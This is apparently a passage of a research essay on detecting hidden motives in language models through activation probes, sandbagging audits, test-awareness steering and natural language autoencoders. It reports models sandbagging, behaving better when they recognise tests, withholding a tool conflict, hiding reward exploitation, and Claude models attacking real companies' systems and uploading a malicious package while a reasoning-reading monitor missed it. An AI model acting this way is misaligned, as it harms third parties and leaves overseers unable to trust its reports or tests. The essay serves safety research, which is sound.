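Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both combined probes with language models in this way, though to detect dangerous requests from users, not deception by the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system, which is meant to detect attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As Claude writes, a linear probe computes a score from its activations, using a running average over tokens so that one odd token is unlikely to raise the score too far. If the score gets too high, the exchange goes to a second language model trained to recognise such requests, and the system bases its decision on the scores from both the probe and the second model.

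Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get past Claude's safeguards to test how independent these checks were. The probe's scores agreed less with the language model's scores than two language models' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a language model also stopped more attacks than combining two language models. But because all the exchanges were attempted attacks, the results are better evidence about which attacks the checks miss than about whether the checks raise the same false alarms on harmless conversations.

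In December 2025 the researchers ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the language model, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system required about 1% more computation.

These figures don't show how many of the 500 flags were right, or how many dangerous exchanges the system missed. The best evidence about misses comes from people hired or invited to attack the system. In about 198,000 attempts over roughly 1,700 hours, they found one method that got detailed answers to most of the eight test questions.

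In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes without very long prompts, because training on long prompts takes far more computing resources. They then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, most of which were harmless computer code. In the harmful prompts, the harmful request came before, after or partway through the code.

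| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 82.1% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring group of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

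The averaging probe caught 86% of attacks on short prompts but fewer than 1% on long prompts. Testing it only on short prompts would not have revealed this drop.

Averaging scores across tokens can hide a harmful request in a long input. Suppose each of the request's 100 tokens scores 10, and every other token scores −1. With 50 other tokens, the average is 6.3, well above zero. With 900,000 others, it is almost exactly −1, about what it would be without the request.

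Using only the highest scores avoids this problem, but gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm on longer prompts. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false alarm, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would trigger one 0.1% of the time, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. The dead salmon's apparent brain activity had the same cause. Averaging scores over groups of ten tokens and taking the highest average is a compromise between the two methods. Training on long prompts also worked, reducing one probe's miss rate on long attacks to 1.3%, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

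Kramár and colleagues also tried using Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the roughly 8% of cases where the probe's result was inconclusive. This gave a lower overall error than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the error estimates were uncertain enough that the ranking could change.

In 2025 Anthropic reported that a detector built on Claude's activations slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25% to the computation required. It cautioned against fully trusting the result until people had tried to defeat the detector. People or models may deliberately try to evade any monitor, and good results on ordinary data do not show that it would withstand such attempts.

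### The shortage of known examples

Kramár and colleagues could find and fix the problem with long prompts because cybersecurity experts had labelled requests as harmful or harmless. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers have no comparable examples of strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to make someone believe something false in order to achieve a goal. Without such examples, nobody can measure a probe's sensitivity to strategic deception.

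One difficulty is distinguishing strategy from reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, but a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the opossum. Researchers can investigate by changing what the model believes about its audience and seeing whether its behaviour changes, but each example takes careful work.

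Smith and colleagues describe a harder case, of a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not detect. It might have planned to conceal its reasons, or it might only have acquired a habit of criticising certain applicants.

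Role-play also makes the labels uncertain. In a scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a guard who assures the President that secret documents are safe. It added descriptions of its posture and expression, as if writing fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The insider-trading test may have the same problem, so a probe that did well on it might be detecting that the model is playing a dishonest character rather than trying to mislead anyone.

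A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, but telling it to stop role-playing almost always got it to drop the characters from MASK. They suspect that Gemini had accepted that it was Qwen. If so, its answer was false but sincere, and labelling it a lie would be a mistake.

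Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems:

- **Look for lies instead of strategic deception.** This is the approach of *Liars' Bench*. Lies are easier to produce, but researchers still have to establish that the model believes the opposite of what it says.
- **Use the model's written reasoning.** A model that writes down a plan to deceive provides a fairly clear label. But a probe trained on such examples might learn to detect the written plan, and this method would label any unwritten deception as honest.
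- **Train a false belief into a model.** Researchers can train a model on documents that describe a fictional fact as true, then train it to lie about that fact. They still need to check whether the model believes it, and the training sometimes fails, especially for implausible facts.
- **Study agents doing realistic tasks.** An agent's actions can contradict what it says, which is better evidence of its beliefs than another statement would be. Realistic tasks also leave more alternative explanations for its behaviour.
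- **Rely on generalisation.** Probes trained on simple lies might also detect strategic deception. Smith and colleagues do not rule this out, but point out that nobody can currently test it.

They are most hopeful about studying agents and do not think the problems are insurmountable. They also describe MASK and *Liars' Bench* as natural first steps.

To measure a probe's sensitivity, researchers need examples of deception from some other source. If a company started using the probe and reviewed whatever it flagged, it would learn how many flags its reviewers judged correct. It might also gradually collect good examples of deception, but only ones the probe could already recognise. In the earlier calculation, the probe misses 5 deceptive transcripts among about 990,000 that it doesn't flag, so someone who read 10,000 of these at random would have only about a 5% chance of finding even one.

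Even with good labels, a probe trained on some lies will detect others only if their activations have something in common. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that stores every response in an enormous table. Some responses might be lies, but their locations in the table wouldn't distinguish them from the rest. The paper also describes a chess program that often makes a certain kind of attack. The attack could emerge each time from the program's search through possible moves, without any part of the program representing it. If deception emerged similarly from a model's computation, there might be no single internal signal for a probe to find.

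### The laboratories change course

On December 1, 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had shifted from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recommends judging research by its results on "proxy tasks", measurable tests connected to a safety goal.

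They came to this view partly through their work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, the team had tried to make these autoencoders reproduce activations more accurately, but this taught them little about whether the features were useful. They had also expected probes built from a few autoencoder features to work better than other probes on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

Their main example of the new approach is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They could do this without knowing how Claude recognises a test, but they had to rule out that the steering itself had caused the misbehaviour, for example by comparing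 it with steering in other directions.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch misbehaviour by reading what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

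Monitors that read activations could help fill this gap, and Lindsey writes that the problem makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy them. But the *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

Other researchers still hope to explain neural networks completely. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers do this work. It lists Chris Olah, Lee Sharkey and Atticus Geiger among them. The DeepMind team doesn't think this work should stop, and accepts that it might succeed with more time and investment.

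Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically, whereas now they can find each one only by trial. A commenter on DeepMind's announcement objected more generally that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories. Researchers who pursue only work with a clear near-term benefit may miss such discoveries. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements.

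*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay that criticises the new approach, argues that if interpretability methods have to beat ordinary monitors on benchmarks, researchers will keep whichever methods win, whether or not they explain anything. The essay also warns that tools for translating activations into words can describe thoughts the model never had.

Experience with production probes supports the pragmatic approach for behaviour that experts can label. Kramár and colleagues made a probe work on long prompts without learning how Gemini represents a cyberattack. The case for deeper understanding is stronger for strategic deception, because there are so few trustworthy examples to test a detector on. People need another reason to trust the detector, and knowing how a model deceives could provide one.

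## Claims that a danger is absent, and claims about why a model acted

When a detector flags nothing, the model may have no hidden motive, or the detector may have missed one. A developer deciding whether to release the model has to judge how likely each possibility is.

### What a silent detector is worth

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and a detector raises a false alarm on 1% of models without one. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would have a hidden motive and 900 would not. The detector would flag 9 of the 900 and not the other 891. The chance that a flagged or unflagged model has a hidden motive then depends on how many of the 100 the detector flags.

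| Share of real cases caught | Real cases missed | Chance of a motive after silence | Chance of a motive after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% (5 of 896) | 91% (95 of 104) |
| 20% | 80 | 8% (80 of 971) | 69% (20 of 29) |

An alarm from either detector is useful evidence of a motive. The lack of an alarm from the weaker detector is little evidence against one, because that detector usually doesn't go off even when there is a motive. Eliminating its false alarms wouldn't help, since there would still be about an 8% chance of a motive when it doesn't go off.

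Running the weaker detector on ten prompts would help if its misses were independent. It would then miss a real motive on all ten prompts only 11% of the time, and ten negative results would lower the chance of a motive to 1.3%. But if the model represents its motive in a way the detector can't read, the detector will probably miss it on every prompt, and the other nine tests will add almost no evidence.

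A test result of 95% doesn't show which row of the table applies. Because real examples are scarce, researchers test detectors on models they have trained or instructed to hide something. A motive that arose by accident during ordinary training might look different inside the model, and the detector might catch only 20% of such cases. Testing more models of the same kind would make the 95% estimate more precise, but wouldn't show whether the detector catches accidental motives at the same rate.

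Knowing the mechanism could help researchers judge when to trust a detector. Suppose they had shown that a model can act on a hidden motive only through certain features, and that the detector reads those features reliably. They could work out what conditions would make the detector fail, as doctors can with the A1C test, and check for them. But it would be hard to show that the model has no other route, because redundant parts of the network might produce the same behaviour without those features.

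### The sandbagging game

Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. A model that hid a dangerous ability this way might reach the public with too few safeguards. But models also do badly for ordinary reasons. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could tell the difference.

One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The team used the password to confirm that these two models still had the hidden abilities. A second team, which didn't know which models had been trained to underperform, had 160 hours of working time to examine all five. It read transcripts, tried different prompts, and used deception probes similar to Apollo Research's. In a second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models.

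| Model | Sandbagging? | Team's confidence that it was, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The second team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The team may have exaggerated its confidence, because it could win only by assigning every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every benign model at most 50%.

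The probes did better than the team's overall verdict. Cedar's deception scores were high on many tests, and later analysis showed they were lower when the prompt contained the password, but the team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. The probes failed to reveal Oak's sandbagging and raised false alarms on Baobab. Maple looked suspicious compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not with a larger, more varied set.

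Catching one sandbagger out of two is very little evidence about sensitivity. A detector that catches 95% of sandbaggers would catch exactly one of two about 10% of the time, and a detector that catches 20% would do so about 32% of the time. We therefore can't tell from the game which row of the earlier table applies to these probes, even for models trained this way.

A model's ordinary weakness can easily look deliberate. Yew, for example, was a copy of a small public model padded with layers that did nothing, so it was weaker than its size suggested. The team expected more from it and became suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed.

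After the game, Taylor and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look inside the models. Features related to hedging, programming errors and refusal were among the most active in the two sandbaggers. But in the original model from which both sandbaggers came, the most active feature on the tests was one for explaining why it can't fulfil an unethical request, although the model hadn't refused anything. They also added random noise to the sandbaggers' weights, which can disrupt sandbagging. The best scores rose by an average of 9.4% on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 3.8% where they were not, but the results varied too much to tell the two kinds of task apart.

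Training worked better. Cedar's performance rose sharply when the team trained it on a single correct answer to a test, and later analysis found that this method would also have worked on Oak. But it raised one of Baobab's scores by 10 percentage points too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to know why it did badly at first.

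The study warns that sandbagging tied to a password may be easier to remove than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals. It also had only one team of detectors and ten models, including five from a practice game.

### Whether a model behaves well because it recognises a test

A model may also pass a safety test because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release and could not rule out that this partly explained the model's low rates of deception (Fortune, 2025).

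Anthropic looked for the cause inside the model. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger during training. They were also active when the model read invented emails meant to tempt it into blackmail. Hua explains in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that the researchers steered against such features, and against directions found by comparing prompts that described a scenario as fictional with prompts that described it as real. The model then mentioned being tested less often. In some cases it also misbehaved more, which accounts for the rise from 0% to about 8% in the previous section.

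This is evidence that awareness of being tested affects how the model behaves, so its test results may be better than its behaviour elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about why awareness has this effect. The model might behave well because it thinks someone is watching. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* points out that recognising a test could instead remind the model of its ethical principles. Both explanations predict that it will behave worse when researchers suppress the awareness. Researchers could compare them by reminding the model of its principles in a scenario that it takes to be real. If it then behaved as well as it does in tests, that would favour the second explanation.

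The awareness features accounted for only a small part of the variation in the model's behaviour between trials. However much the researchers suppressed the representations of awareness they had found, the model still behaved at least about as well as earlier Claude models. This is reassuring, but they could not suppress any representations they had not found.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had been modest so far.

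### Translating activations into words

Steering requires researchers to guess which representation matters. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that can suggest one. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text. The second sees only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards them for making the rebuilt activation, ĥ, close to the original, h:

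share of variation explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. This is the same measure as R² for probes, and the finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Nothing in this training directly rewards true statements, and NLAs often invent details. Given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a source that the text did not mention. Statements about general themes were more reliable than specific claims, and statements repeated at several tokens were also more reliable. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they can't check claims about a model's thinking that way.

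The researchers therefore looked for other evidence when they used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA described the user as a Russian speaker long before the model began its answer in Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the NLA's references to Russian began before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected a fault in the training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. This is good evidence about the cause, and it doesn't depend on trusting the NLA.

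In another case, the model used a calculator tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this explanation. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model processed the problem, and this earlier answer influenced the final one more than the tool's result did.

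The NLA's output also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The graph supports their account of where the answer came from, but their view of the model's intentions depends mostly on the NLA.

The researchers checked whether the NLA's reports of test awareness changed as expected. The reports mentioned a test in only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing tests. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of these 10 the model never said that it suspected a test. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the rate of mentions fell or stayed the same, though some of the differences could be due to chance. They conclude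 that NLAs can detect unspoken awareness, but that a 20% rate of mentions does not mean the model is 20% sure it is being tested.

NLAs can also miss a good deal. In one blackmail test, the model's responses mentioned suspicion of a test more often than the NLA's output did. The researchers applied the NLA to only 50 tokens from each long response, which may explain some of the gap, but the NLA also failed to mention a test at tokens right next to the model's own remarks about one.

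A similar problem arose with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit errors in the program that scores its answers, and to hide this. An NLA that read activations just before the middle of the network often described this motive. An NLA that read a later layer, two-thirds of the way through, never did, although it mentioned some of the resulting habits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew where to look because earlier research had found a related feature near the middle. An auditor of an unfamiliar model might have picked the later layer and concluded that the model had no hidden motive.

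### Why a harmful purpose leads to wrong answers

In November 2025, Anthropic published a preliminary study that shows how researchers can test rival explanations in turn. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of the study's questions, each of which had two possible answers. When a statement before each question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer, the model answered 62 correctly (48.1%).

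The model usually still represented the right answer when the harmful statement was present. A feature that normally marks the correct option was more active on that option in 93% of these cases. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that the harmful context changed which answer the model represented as correct.

They next considered whether the model selected the right answer and then reversed it. In ordinary multiple-choice questions, certain attention heads attend most to the correct option and pass its letter forward. If a later part of the model had reversed the selection, these heads would still have attended most to the correct option. Instead, the heads often attended more to the wrong one, so something had interfered before or during the selection.

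The third possibility was that the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests interferes with these heads. The researchers found that features linked to refusal and to harmful phrases reduced the heads' attention to the options. The right and wrong options then received similar amounts of attention, and the wrong one often received more. Interventions on these features supported this explanation.

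They had also expected the refusal features to suppress the features for correct answers directly, but found no significant interaction. The refusal features instead interacted strongly with features for harmful phrases.

The explanation accounts for much more than a location would, since it describes what several parts do and how they affect one another. It also fits an accuracy close to 50%. If the model had deliberately chosen the wrong answer every time, its accuracy would have been close to zero. But it might have deliberately answered only about half of the questions wrong, so the accuracy alone doesn't rule out a deliberate choice.

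Some of the behaviour remains unexplained. In 7% of cases, the feature for correct answers was more active on the wrong option. Part of the interference came from activity that the researchers' features didn't capture. The model answered every question correctly before its later training, with or without the harmful statement, but the researchers don't know whether that training created the mechanism or adapted an existing one.

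### Investigating real incidents

In 2026 Anthropic had to explain why several Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

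Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet it was using was simulated. In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In its September assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements.

Most of the evidence for the new view came from experiments on the models' behaviour. The researchers took each result Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed it to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only 1% of its actions.

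They also restarted the model from points in the transcript with altered evidence. At one of these points, when the signs of the real internet were made clearer, the model said its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead with its plan in about 45% of runs. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. So a sincere belief that the environment was simulated can't fully explain what it did. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly.

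The same method pointed to a different cause for Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company. It attacked or explored the target in about 69% of unmodified runs and 67% of runs with added evidence that the company was real. When a notice on the company's system prohibited access, the rate fell to 23%, and with a direct instruction it fell to zero. Its behaviour therefore depended more on whether it thought it had permission than on whether the company was real.

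The evidence from inside Mythos 5 was weaker. In 234 actions, its written reasoning called the environment simulated, and for 44 of these (19%) an NLA indicated that the environment was real. This might mean the model had unspoken doubts. To judge how strong the evidence is, we would need to know how often the NLA indicates a real environment when a model sincerely believes it is in a simulation.

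The NLA also described 103 of the model's 2,430 answers to later questions (4%) as rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But Anthropic notes that the model was arguing in these answers that its environment was simulated, so the NLA may only have been describing the text.

For another model, the researchers found similar signals in 10 of 210 answers that continued the attack, and no reliable signal in answers that ended it. This comparison doesn't rule out the innocent explanation either, because an answer that ends the attack contains no argument for continuing. Anthropic called the internal evidence for Mythos 5 weakly suggestive and inconclusive on its own. It put more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, despite their limits.

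The incidents also show that a detector's silence can be weak evidence that a danger is absent. Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious, but they had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. One of Anthropic's monitors, which read the model's reasoning along with its actions, would have flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did, because its judgements relied on the claim that everything was simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

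### What different safety claims need

| Safety claim | Evidence it needs | Is a location enough? |
|---|---|---|
| This transcript deserves human review | Sensitivity and false alarms measured on realistic data, and an estimate of how common the problem is | Yes, if a detector there is accurate enough |
| The model behaves differently when it recognises a test | Suppressing the awareness changes the behaviour, and similar changes in other directions do not | Yes, if interventions show that the model uses it |
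| The model has lost dangerous knowledge | Serious attempts to recover the knowledge fail, including further training | No, but it can help people choose what to edit |
| The model acted for a particular reason | Tests on which rival explanations predict different results, preferably using several methods | No |
| The model has no hidden motive | High sensitivity to motives unlike those in the tests, or proof that any such motive would have to affect what the detector reads | No |
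| The model will behave safely in new conditions | Knowledge of the algorithm and its limits, and tests of cases where rival explanations disagree | No |
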